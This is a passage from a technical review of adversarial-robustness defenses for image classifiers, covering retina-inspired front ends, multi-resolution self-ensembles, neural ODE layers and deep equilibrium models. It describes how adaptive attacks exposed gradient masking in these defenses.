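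Two papers do consider attacks. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) puts a fixed filter, modeled on the electrical connections between cells in the retina, in front of a convolutional network and reports gains against several attacks. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) uses the same two ingredients as DIGN in the previous section: noise and a filter that preserves shapes, which people rely on heavily to recognize objects. The paper acknowledges that gradient masking hinders the PGD attack in standard adversarial training, and suggests training with BPDA and EOT instead. Until someone does that, it is hard to know how much such a front end adds to adversarial training.

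### Sparse coding, peripheral blur and feedback

V1 neurons also compete, so only a few respond strongly at any moment. Teti, Kenyon and colleagues (2022) built this into *LCANets*, whose first layer describes each image x with as few features as possible by solving

$$\min_a \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \Phi a\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a\|_1$$

The columns of Φ are learned patterns, and a contains the strength of each. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction of the image, and the second penalizes using many patterns. The layer finds the solution through a series of small updates in which active neurons suppress others with similar patterns. If two patterns fit an edge almost equally well, the neuron for the slightly better one stays active and reduces the other's activity to zero.

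LCANets were significantly more accurate than standard networks on corrupted images. Teti and colleagues ran what they describe as the first white-box attacks on a sparse coding layer and found it not very robust, although researchers had expected sparse coding to resist attacks too. The weakness isn't too surprising, since a small change to the image can reverse which of two similar patterns wins, much as in k-WTA. The layer did make adversarially trained networks more robust when used as their front end. This result is more useful to anyone considering the module, but it needs confirmation from attacks designed for the combined network.

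Other front ends copy the eye's uneven sharpness. Human vision is sharp only in the fovea, a small area at the center of gaze, and becomes blurrier and less colorful toward the edges. Shah, Kashaf and Raj (2023) imitated this with R-Blur, which adds noise to an image, then blurs it and removes color according to the distance from a chosen fixation point. Networks trained on these images were up to 25% more accurate on perturbed images, including both attacks and corruptions.

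Blurring removes some perturbations almost entirely and barely weakens others. If neighboring pixels alternate between +8/255 and −8/255, blurring averages the changes to nearly zero, but when a whole patch shifts by +8/255, the middle of the patch keeps the full shift. An attacker who includes the blur in the gradient calculation will find broad changes like the second one.

Most image classifiers also lack the feedback found in the brain, where connections from later visual areas back to earlier ones often outnumber the forward connections. In *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024) tested a network with four convolutional layers in which each layer also sends signals back to the one before it. The image stays fixed while the layers repeatedly update one another, and the network makes its prediction once they reach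 a steady state. The researchers hoped that a slightly perturbed image would settle into the same state as the clean one.

The researchers attacked the feedback network with 20-step PGD, computing gradients through its repeated updates, and with AutoAttack, Square Attack and another gradient attack. Averaged over all attacks and perturbation budgets, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58% for the feedback network, 43% for an ordinary network with the same number of layers, and 60% and 61% for two adversarially trained networks. The paper calls the feedback network's robustness "comparable" to that of adversarial training.

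This average is hard to interpret because an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has close to 0% accuracy at the usual budgets, so an average of 43% must include many budgets too small to matter much. Differences at the larger budgets nearly disappear in such an average, and under PGD and AutoAttack the adversarially trained networks did better. Mansingh and colleagues did check that running the network for more than about 70 updates before attacking it made no further difference. This shows that the predictions had settled, but not that the gradient remained usable after passing back through all those updates. Earlier feedback networks modeled on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its own input, had shown only marginal robustness.

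### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

The boldest recent claim for a defense inspired by vision comes from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). The researchers observed that people never classify a single frozen image, because their eyes constantly make tiny jumps and parts of a scene appear at different levels of sharpness as the gaze moves. Even the smallest jumps shift the image by more than the finest detail the eye can resolve. The jumps are usually thought to keep the image from fading, but the researchers suggested that the jumps also make vision more robust.

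Their network therefore receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions (32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 pixels). It scales the smaller versions back up and stacks all four into a 12-channel input. Each version gets its own random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and color.

The second component is an ensemble inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on the output of each layer and found that attacks on the final layer had little effect on the predictions from earlier layers. When an attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the classifiers on most of the intermediate layers still predicted a dog, so they combined the layers' predictions by vote.

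An attacker could control a plain average by pushing one predictor to an extreme score, so the CrossMax voting rule is designed to limit any single predictor's influence. It subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. It then takes the median for each class, or the third-highest value when the predictors are layers of one network.

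Suppose three layers give "dog" and "car" the scores (2, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 20), and an attack has taken over the last layer. The averages are 1.7 for dog and 7.3 for car, so car wins. The first subtraction changes the scores to (0, −1), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). The highest remaining score for each class is 0, so the second subtraction changes nothing. The medians are 0 for dog and −1 for car, so dog wins.

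With a pretrained ResNet-152, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported these results under the version of AutoAttack for random models, at ε = 8/255. Both of their rows combine three copies of the layered ensemble:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| Light adversarial training | 78.13% | 51.28% |
| Best model on RobustBench at the time | 73.71% | 42.67% |

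Adversarial perturbations against the network also seemed to resemble the target class instead of noise, and the paper proposes that models with this property tend to be robust.

There were reasons to be cautious about the results even before anyone designed an attack specifically for this defense. The CIFAR-10 results come from only 128 test images, so their standard error is about 4 points. The paper also lists lower accuracies after the second of the two attacks, 68.75% and 37.32% for the model without adversarial training. The higher figures seem to come from running the finished adversarial examples through the network again with new noise, which makes some of them fail. AutoAttack normally requires an image to survive every attack, and by that rule the CIFAR-100 model would fall below the leaderboard's best.

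The voting rule also interferes with gradients. For each class, only one layer supplies the median or third-highest score, so the gradient carries information about that layer but not about most of the others. When the attacker weakens that layer, another may supply the score instead. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described this as a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker", though they considered gradient masking very unlikely. An attack on one layer leaves most others unaffected, but a white-box attacker can attack all of them together, for instance by using the average of their scores in place of the voting rule.

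Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the randomness and the voting rule severely mask gradients. They then used standard adaptive attack techniques, running PGD in several rounds, each refining the previous round's perturbation. The first version of their paper reported accuracy close to zero.

That result was partly an error. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) tried to reproduce it and found that the code measured the budget from the start of each round instead of from the original image. The largest pixel change therefore grew from 8/255 after one round to 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after all twenty. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake within days. One line of code comparing each finished adversarial example with its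 original image would have caught the error.

The corrected attack still broke the defense. At a true budget of 8/255, Zhang and colleagues reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They used 100 test images, so each final figure has a standard error of about 3 points, much smaller than either drop.

Fort replied that they had attacked a demonstration version of the defense. When he ran his own adaptive attack on a stronger version, which used all 54 layers of the ResNet-152, accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed above 20%. He calls this figure preliminary. It may well be right, but it is less than half the accuracy originally claimed and well below what adversarial training achieves.

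He also argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count as failures, because they change what people see. At a lecture, he showed two attacked images and a short list of classes, and the audience mostly chose the same wrong answers as the network, "road" for a house and "mountain" for the sea. This can happen with such small pictures, but two examples don't show how often. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. This suggests that ambiguous images could explain about ten of the 51 points of accuracy that the corrected attack removed on that dataset.

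## Neural ODE layers

The feedback network in the previous section reached its prediction through many small updates. A neural ODE layer replaces such updates with a continuous process governed by a differential equation. Mathematicians have long studied how small disturbances grow or shrink in such equations, and several groups have used this work to design layers that should resist attacks.

### From residual blocks to a differential equation

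Chen, Rubanova and colleagues introduced the neural ODE in 2018 (ODE stands for ordinary differential equation). The layer treats its input features as the starting point x(0) of a path, and a small network f, with weights θ, sets the speed and direction at every moment:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x(t), t; \theta)$$

The layer's output is x(T), the point that the features have reached at time T.

A computer has to approximate the path with a solver. The simplest solver, Euler's method, follows the current direction for a short time h and then asks f for a new one:

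$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h\, f(x_k)$$

With h = 1, this Euler step is a residual block, which adds a small network's output to its input. A residual network is therefore a neural ODE in which each block is one Euler step of size 1.

Suppose f(x) = −x, x(0) = 1 and T = 1, so the exact output is 0.368. One Euler step gives 0, and ten steps of size 0.1 give 0.349. RK4, a fourth-order method that evaluates f four times per step and combines the results, gives 0.375 in a single step.

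Euler and RK4 usually run with a fixed step size. An adaptive solver chooses its own. DOPRI5, a common one, makes a fourth-order and a fifth-order estimate of each step and divides their difference by a tolerance set by the user. If the result, err, is at most 1, the solver accepts the step. Otherwise it tries again with a smaller one. Either way, the next step size is roughly

$$h_{\text{new}} = h \cdot 0.9 \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{\text{err}}\Big)^{1/5}$$

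with limits on how fast it can change. An err of 0.5 lengthens the step by 3%, while an err of 32 makes the solver repeat the step at 45% of its length.

### Why the paths might resist an attack

One argument for robustness is that if f is reasonably smooth, paths from different starting points can't reach the same point at the same time. With a single feature, a path that starts between two others must therefore stay between them, which seems to limit how much an attacker can change the output.

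However, the two outer paths can move apart. If dx/dt = x, paths that start at 0.9 and 1.1 never cross, but the gap between them grows from 0.2 to 4.0 by T = 3. With many features, a path can also go around its neighbors. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) add in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* that two inputs on the same path can get different classes, because the prediction depends only on where each input is at time T.

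A bound on the growth of the gap would be more useful. If f changes by at most K times the distance between two points, then

$$\|x'(T) - x(T)\| \le e^{KT}\, \|x'(0) - x(0)\|$$

*Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Chu, Wei and Zhao, 2020) uses a bound of this type to argue that neural ODEs are naturally robust, while residual networks lose the protection because their step size is 1. But the proof also works with a step size of 1. It limits the growth of a disturbance in a residual network with n blocks to a factor of (1 + K)ⁿ, which is smaller than the eᴷⁿ for a neural ODE with T = n. The bound can also be far too loose to be useful. The paper's CIFAR-10 network ran to T = 500, so even a K of 0.1 would allow a disturbance to grow by a factor of 5 × 10²¹.

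Without adversarial training, the paper's neural ODE kept 59.06% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255, against 41.6% to 44.7% for three adversarially trained networks, although its clean accuracy was only 69.94%. Other figures in the paper suggest that the attacks were failing. Under a one-step attack, accuracy barely fell when ε rose from 8/255 (60.70%) to 20/255 (60.67%). On handwritten digits, the network kept 75.23% under PGD at ε = 0.5, which is large enough to turn any image uniform gray and so limits any classifier to about 11%. That attack's 40 steps of 0.01 could move a pixel only 0.4 from its random starting point, too little to cross the range of allowed values. On CIFAR-10, the network also failed under Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels.

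Yan and colleagues (2019) tried to improve on plain neural ODEs with TisODE, a "time-invariant steady" version. Its f doesn't depend on t, so if a perturbation moves the features forward along their own path, they reach at time T the point that the clean features would reach slightly later. TisODE therefore penalizes movement between T and 2T, which keeps the perturbed and clean outputs close. This works for perturbations along the path, but with dozens or thousands of features, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to it.

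*Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023) retested TisODE on CIFAR-10, where it scored 50.34% under PGD and a plain neural ODE scored 49.18%. Under a one-step attack at 8/255, TisODE scored slightly lower than the plain model, 37.46% against 38.12%. PGD was weaker than the one-step attack, even though the paper lists its budget as 0.2, so neither PGD score is good evidence of robustness.

### What Lyapunov stability guarantees

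Stable dynamics are a better argument for robustness than non-crossing paths because they shrink disturbances, but they can also shrink the distance between classes. If dx/dt = −x, a gap of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.01 by T = 3. The gap between a cat and a dog shrinks by the same factor, so the attacker's position relative to the class boundary stays the same. *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (Luo, Zou and Huang, 2025) raises this objection to designs that pull all features toward one point. A useful layer has to shrink disturbances within a class while keeping the classes apart.

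Most designers rely on Lyapunov stability, which concerns disturbances that never grow beyond a chosen size. A solution x(t) is stable in this sense if, for every δ > 0, there is some r > 0 such that

$$\|x'(0) - x(0)\| \le r \;\Rightarrow\; \|x'(t) - x(t)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

The definition only requires that r exists. Consider

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + \frac{x^3}{c^2}$$

If x starts between −c and c, it returns to 0, but if it starts outside that range, it moves away ever faster. The point 0 is Lyapunov stable whether c is 10 or 0.000001, so a proof of stability is not enough to determine whether the layer withstands a given attack. The disturbance r is also measured in the features that enter the layer, not in pixels, and earlier layers may have greatly amplified a pixel perturbation of 8/255.

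### SONet and the attacks that broke it

The most informative study of a stabilized layer comes from Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*. As the title suggests, they both designed the layer and found out what was wrong with it. Their network, SONet, couples two sets of features, x and z:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(-W^{\top}z - \gamma x), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \sigma(Wx - \gamma z)$$

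Here σ is an increasing activation function, and γ is a small amount of damping. The same weights W appear in both equations with opposite signs. Without σ and γ, the combined vector (x, z) would rotate, which would leave the length of any disturbance unchanged.

Huang and colleagues present a theorem that the full layer is Lyapunov stable, but, as usual, it gives no value for r. The proof also bounds the length of a single solution, while the theorem concerns the distance between two. In a linear system, the first bound implies the second because the difference between two solutions is itself a solution, but this no longer holds when σ makes the equations nonlinear. The theorem also requires some damping, but the experiments set γ to 0 by default.

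They tested the full SONet and a ten-layer ResNet in which the stabilized block replaced only the first layer. Neither had any adversarial training. The comparison network was an ordinary ten-layer ResNet trained with TRADES. All the attacks were on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031:

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
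| ResNet with stabilized first block | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| ResNet with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

Under 20-step PGD, changing one layer seemed to beat adversarial training by 17 points, with 15 points more clean accuracy. The last two columns reverse this result. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which follows the gradient of a logit margin instead of the cross-entropy loss, fooled the modified ResNet on every image. SPSA uses no gradients and estimates a direction from the model's outputs at random nearby points. It was much weaker than PGD against the TRADES network but 50 points stronger against the stabilized block, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

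### How the solver disturbs the gradient

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues trained networks with different solvers, this time with a larger base network, WideResNet-34-10. They also tried a plain neural ODE without the stabilizing structure. The fixed-step solvers used steps of size 1:

| Network | Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilized first block | Euler | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
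| Stabilized first block | RK4 | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Stabilized first block | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| Stabilized first block | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| Plain neural ODE | Euler | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain neural ODE | RK4 | 87.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain neural ODE | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |
| Plain neural ODE | DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 87.54% | 36.19% | 7.75% |

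Two other adaptive solvers also made the stabilized block look robust. The apparent robustness depends on the solver, and some of it occurs even without the stabilizing structure.

A large Euler step can break the stability that the theorem guarantees. For a pure rotation at speed 1, an Euler step of size 1 lengthens a disturbance by 41%. This might explain the zeros for Euler, but it explains the rest of the table poorly. If the exact equation were protecting the network, solving it more accurately should help, or at least do no harm. But with DOPRI5, tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 lowered accuracy under 1,000-step PGD by 17 points.

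Huang and colleagues blame the solver's choice of step size. The solver sets its steps based on the features, so the steps change when an attacker changes the image. In a plain neural ODE with a tolerance of 0.1, DOPRI5 took two steps, and the boundary between them moved from time 0.262 at the start of an attack to 0.253 after 100 PGD iterations and 0.244 after 1,000. With a tolerance of 0.001, the solver had added an extra step by the 1,000th iteration.

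The output can jump when a small change in the input makes the solver take an extra step. In the earlier example, dx/dt = −x with T = 1, suppose a toy solver tries a single Euler step and compares it with a second-order estimate. The Euler step gives 0 and the better estimate gives 0.5x, so with a tolerance of 0.5 the solver accepts the step if x is at most 1. If x is larger, it takes two steps of 0.5, which give 0.25x. The output is therefore 0 at x = 0.99 and about 0.25 at x = 1.01. The slopes on either side, 0 and 0.25, don't reveal the jump. This is the same problem as with k-WTA, and a looser tolerance allows larger jumps.

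The jumps can't fully explain the result, though, because CW also uses gradients that pass through the solver, and it succeeded completely. The cross-entropy loss probably plays a part. The adjoint method, a common way to differentiate a neural ODE, computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward in time, with its own tolerance. If the network is very confident, the cross-entropy gradient might be around 10⁻⁶ when it enters this equation. With an absolute tolerance of 0.1, the solver would accept almost any step, since even an error as large as the gradient is far below the tolerance. A logit margin has a gradient of ordinary size, so the solver would have to compute it more carefully. This is a guess about SONet, but an evaluator can easily check it on any neural ODE by multiplying the loss by a million before differentiating. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the gradient's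 direction, so if the attack improves, the solver was the problem.

Another useful test is to record the solver's steps for the current image, differentiate through them while holding them fixed, and record new steps after each update. The forward pass stays exact, as in BPDA, and the gradient no longer depends on a second solver.

Some designers have used the solver's tolerance as a defense. Carrara and colleagues found that networks resist attacks better when they run at a looser tolerance than the one used in training, according to *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2025). Attackers usually use the training tolerance, but a white-box attacker can read the new one and use it instead.

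### SODEF on top of a robust network

Kang and colleagues (2021) proposed SODEF, which places a neural ODE between a feature extractor and the output layer. They wanted the features of each training image to sit at a stable resting point, so that slightly perturbed features would drift back to it. The training loss penalizes movement at those features and encourages nearby trajectories to converge. The output layer uses fixed class vectors whose directions are as far apart as possible, which keeps the resting points of different classes separate.

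Kang and colleagues also added SODEF to a network that was already adversarially trained, so its contribution can be measured. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-evaluated it in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, along with other defenses that do extra computation on each test image. None made the underlying network significantly more robust, and some made it less robust.

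RobustBench's figures for SODEF on a WideResNet-70-16 show the same thing. Accuracy is about 71% under standard AutoAttack, but about 64% when the evaluation includes adversarial examples built on the base network without the ODE layer. The base network alone scores just under 67%, so the layer appeared to add more than 4 percentage points but actually lowered accuracy by at least 2. Building adversarial examples on the base network takes about the least effort of any attack for testing a layer added to a finished network.

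De Marinis and colleagues tested SODEF's separated class vectors without its stable resting points, in a small network. Under a one-step attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.006, the network's accuracy was 30.39%, compared with 32.11% with an ordinary output layer.

### Stability with a number attached

Recent methods try to control how much disturbances grow, instead of only proving that the dynamics are stable. Kuehn and Wöhrer measure the growth with the finite-time Lyapunov exponent,

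$$\lambda = \frac{1}{T}\ln \left\| \frac{\partial x(T)}{\partial x(0)} \right\|$$

which is the average growth rate of the worst tiny disturbance. With λ = 0.3 and T = 10, such a disturbance grows about twentyfold. They add a penalty on large exponents to the training loss and demonstrate it on a two-dimensional toy problem, two interlocking half-moons of points.

Penalizing growth over the whole path hardly changed the predictions, because the final linear layer compensated for the weaker dynamics. Penalizing only the first fifth of the path did widen the zone of low confidence between the classes. The first result is a warning for the other methods in this section, since a layer can become less sensitive without making the whole network less sensitive. It is not yet known whether the early penalty would help an image classifier.

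De Marinis and colleagues compute the smallest change to the layer's weights that keeps the growth factor below e^{δT} for a chosen δ, then retrain the rest of the network around the new weights. Unlike Lyapunov stability, this gives a numerical bound for the layer (a later section covers bounds for whole networks). They tested small networks on CIFAR-10, the SVHN house numbers and two sets of 28×28 grayscale images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at ε = 0.006 (about 1.5/255) rose from 32.11% to 47.27%, and clean accuracy also rose slightly.

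The 15-point gain is large, and the mechanism has a sound mathematical basis. But all the attacks took a single step, and the CIFAR-10 perturbation budget was less than a fifth of the usual one. De Marinis and colleagues also chose the best δ separately for each attack size, so the clean and robust figures may come from different networks. Testing one fixed network using PGD with a margin loss would be much more convincing.

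Zubov-Net, from Luo and colleagues, gives each class its own resting point and a basin, the region from which features flow to that point. For each class, it learns a function W that should equal 0 at the resting point and rise to 1 at the edge of the basin. The network predicts the class with the lowest W, so each basin also serves as that class's decision region. One training loss makes the learned basins match the true dynamics, and others steer images into the right basin and push the basins apart. This addresses a weakness of earlier designs, in which the stable regions were unrelated to the class boundaries.

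Zubov-Net was tested on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 was 59.94%, against 57.36% for SODEF and 52.48% for an ordinary ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 figure shows that the attack was weak, because an undefended network should be close to 0% under this attack, as in the first section's comparison of training methods. Two other results also suggest a weak attack. Doubling the budget lowered Zubov-Net's accuracy by just 0.57 points, and a one-step attack was more effective than PGD against all the networks in the comparison. The solver doesn't seem to be responsible this time, because replacing DOPRI5 with fixed Euler steps lowered accuracy by only about 2 points and the ordinary ResNet was affected too.

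Luo and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at 16/255, and Zubov-Net's accuracy was 6.84%, compared with 57.81% under their ten-step version of Auto-PGD at the same budget. Two other stabilized neural ODEs scored 3.31% and 4.32% under AutoAttack. Combining Zubov-Net with TRADES raised its accuracy to 25.81%, while the best of three adversarially trained networks without Zubov-Net reached 25.13%. With 10,000 test images, this 0.7-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the stability mechanism may have added little or nothing to adversarial training.

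## Deep equilibrium layers

A deep equilibrium layer, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, updates its features until they settle, whereas a neural ODE layer stops at a fixed time T even if its features are still changing. Researchers expected a settled state to resist small disturbances, much as a marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a nudge.

### One layer, applied until it settles

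A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) replaces a stack of different layers with a single layer f that it applies over and over. Each application takes in the image x as well as the current features z. The output is the fixed point z*, which another application would leave unchanged:

$$z^* = f(z^*; x)$$

If f(z; x) = 0.5z + x and x = 1, applying the layer repeatedly from z = 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. Solving z = 0.5z + x directly gives z* = 2x. Real models usually reach the fixed point faster with a solver such as Broyden's method, which estimates the layer's slopes as it goes and uses them to take larger steps.

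Differentiating both sides of the equation gives the gradient of the loss without going back through the solver's steps:

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,u^*, \qquad u^* = \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\,u^* + \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

All the derivatives are taken at z*. The equation for u* is another fixed-point problem, which a second solver handles. In the example, if the loss is z*, then u* = 0.5u* + 1, so u* = 2 and the gradient is 2, which matches the derivative of z* = 2x. This implicit gradient saves a lot of memory because the model doesn't need to store intermediate features. But it is correct only if the first solver has found a fixed point.

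### Why a fixed point might absorb an attack

If something pushes z from 2 to 5 in the example, the next values are 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375, and the layer soon returns to 2. The fixed point is a local attractor, so people expected DEQs to be robust.

However, an attacker changes x, not z, and the layer takes in the changed x at every step. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 moves the fixed point from 2 to 2.2, and the layer settles there just as firmly. More generally, if each application shrinks differences in z by a factor k and multiplies differences in x by at most c, a perturbation δ can move the fixed point by up to

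$$\frac{c}{1-k}\,\|\delta\|$$

This is 2c‖δ‖ for k = 0.5 but 100c‖δ‖ for k = 0.99, so an attractor can still amplify an attack a great deal.

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2022) confirmed that the attractor alone gives no protection. With ordinary training, the paper's DEQ had 92.53% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% under ten-step PGD. The implicit gradient then caused problems in adversarial training.

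### When the solver fails

They trained a DEQ on PGD examples at ε = 8/255, with eight solver steps for the prediction and seven for the gradient. The attacks gave wildly different results:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| 10-step PGD, implicit gradient | 79.97% |
| 1,000-step PGD, implicit gradient | 80.10% |
| 10-step PGD, unrolled gradient | 37.07% |
| 1,000-step PGD, unrolled gradient | 36.39% |
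| Square Attack | 5.95% |

The unrolled gradient, explained below, comes from a few ordinary applications of the layer. PGD with the implicit gradient made the images slightly easier to classify than the clean images. Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses only class scores, fooled the model on almost every image.

Yang, Pang and Liu measured the solver's relative error, ‖f(z) − z‖ / ‖f(z)‖, which is zero at a fixed point. The error stayed above 0.75 at every step, so the solver never reached a fixed point.

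A small change to the example shows how the implicit gradient can mislead an attacker. Let f(z; x) = −1.5z + x. The fixed point is 0.4x, so the implicit gradient is 0.4. But applying the layer repeatedly with x = 1 gives 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625 and, after eight steps, about −9.85. The model's actual output is therefore about −9.85x, so the implicit gradient has the wrong sign, and an attacker who wants to raise the output should lower x.

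As with k-WTA, adversarial training can favor a network that misleads the training attack. In a similar run, Yang, Pang and Liu tracked the layer's spectral radius, the factor by which each application eventually multiplies a tiny difference in z. The radius rose far above 1 during training, as in the −1.5 example, while accuracy under the faulty attack stayed above 60%. Penalizing large slopes more heavily didn't restore convergence.

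Two other changes worked. The first was to use 18 solver steps for the prediction and 20 for the gradient. Accuracy under PGD was then 39.92% with the implicit gradient and 40.00% with the unrolled one, and Square Attack was weaker than both, leaving accuracy at 47.20%. The second change, training with the unrolled gradient, worked better still. Eight solver steps were then enough to reduce the relative error to 0.04, accuracy under PGD was 42.67%, and training was faster.

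### Attacking the intermediate states

Even when the solver converges, the implicit gradient depends only on the equilibrium z*, so the backward pass skips the intermediate states z₁, z₂ and so on. These states all have the same shape, so the output layer can classify any of them. A defender can therefore stop the solver early or average the states, and an attack that targets z* may fail.

In a deep equilibrium model (DEQ) trained with 50 solver steps, stopping the solver early gave 75.25% accuracy under PGD aimed at the final state, which would beat RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 model. PGD aimed at an intermediate state reduced accuracy to 12.44%.

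Yang, Pang and Liu developed two ways to get gradients for intermediate states. The simultaneous adjoint updates an estimate of u* alongside the forward solver. Broyden's method already maintains a matrix Bₙ, an approximate inverse of the slopes of f(z) − z, and the adjoint reuses it:

$$u_{n+1} = u_n - \beta B_n\Big[\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\,u_n + \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} - u_n\Big]$$

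Here β is a step size, and the derivatives are taken at zₙ instead of z*. The bracketed term is the error in uₙ as a solution to the equation for u*, which each update is meant to correct. Multiplying uₙ by ∂f/∂x gives the attacker a gradient for that stage of the computation. The estimate doesn't have to converge, as long as it leads to adversarial examples.

The other method, unrolling, starts from a state zₙ and applies the layer k more times with some damping:

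$$\hat z \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\hat z + \lambda f(\hat z; x)$$

The attacker then backpropagates through these k steps as if they were ordinary layers. With k = 5 and λ = 0.5, the settings used in training, this gives a slope of 1.53 for the first example instead of the true value of 2. The sign is still correct, and PGD needs only the sign.

The best state to attack isn't obvious in advance. For a model that stopped at z₃, PGD with the gradient from the final state left 51.90% accuracy, while unrolling a single step from z₁ left 29.38%. An evaluator therefore has to try many combinations of n and k, as well as the average gradient over all states. With only eight solver steps, it should also be possible to store every step and differentiate through the whole solver, including its updates of Bₙ. This would give up the memory savings, which an attacker doesn't need. Yang, Pang and Liu don't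 seem to have tried this attack.

### Against ordinary networks of the same size

Yang, Pang and Liu compared two DEQs with the ordinary networks from Pang and colleagues' study of training settings, matching the number of parameters. The DEQs classify the average of their intermediate states, which was the most robust option, and the table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the gradient estimates:

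| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 million | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| DEQ-Large | 10 million | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| DEQ-XL | 48 million | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

They describe the DEQs as competitive with the ordinary networks or even slightly more robust, and the larger DEQ is 1.9 points ahead under AutoAttack. But the networks should be compared by their lowest accuracy under any attack, which is 47.12% and 51.70% for the DEQs and 48.51% and 52.19% for the ordinary networks. These differences of 1.4 and 0.5 points are small enough to be due to chance, especially with one training run per network. The DEQs also lose 2.9 and 4.9 points of clean accuracy, which is too much to attribute to chance.

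Even these figures probably overstate the DEQs' robustness. Ten-step PGD lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did on both, which Yang, Pang and Liu attribute partly to inaccurate gradients. They also used the lowest accuracy under any single attack, whereas a stricter test would count an image as robust only if it survived every attack. The results also depend heavily on the averaging. When the DEQs classified the final state, as DEQs normally do, AutoAttack with unrolled gradients reduced their accuracy to 37.27% and 43.97%. Averaging may make the model more robust, or it may just make it harder to attack with approximate gradients.

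The training recipe, however, probably hurt the DEQs' results. It used the Adam optimizer and no weight decay, and both choices resemble settings that lowered ordinary networks' scores by several points in Pang and colleagues' tests. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried the usual weight decay of 0.0005, but training broke down after about 20 epochs.

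### Later training methods

Yang, Li and colleagues wanted to control the whole path to the fixed point, not just its end. During adversarial training, they computed the loss on a randomly chosen intermediate state. At test time, they also adjusted the image while the solver was running. After every second solver step, ten small gradient steps changed the image, by at most ε per pixel value, to lower the entropy of the prediction:

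$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is high when the probabilities p are spread over many classes. Over three-quarters of clean images had lower entropy than their attacked versions, which suggested that lowering entropy might steer an attacked image back toward the correct class.

They attacked each model with 144 versions of the unrolled gradient and ran AutoAttack with the strongest. These are the lowest accuracies on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

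| Model | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.51% | 49.14% |
| DEQ | 47.58% | 50.33% |
| DEQ with random-state loss | 48.09% | 49.64% |
| DEQ with entropy reduction | 49.31% | 50.52% |
| DEQ with both | 43.79% | 51.50% |

The best DEQ has 2.4 points higher robust accuracy than ResNet-18 and 2.6 points lower clean accuracy. But half of that robustness lead was already present without the new methods, and the same combination lowered accuracy by 3.8 points under plain adversarial training. Because the methods' effect depends on the training recipe, repeated runs are needed before anyone can rely on them.

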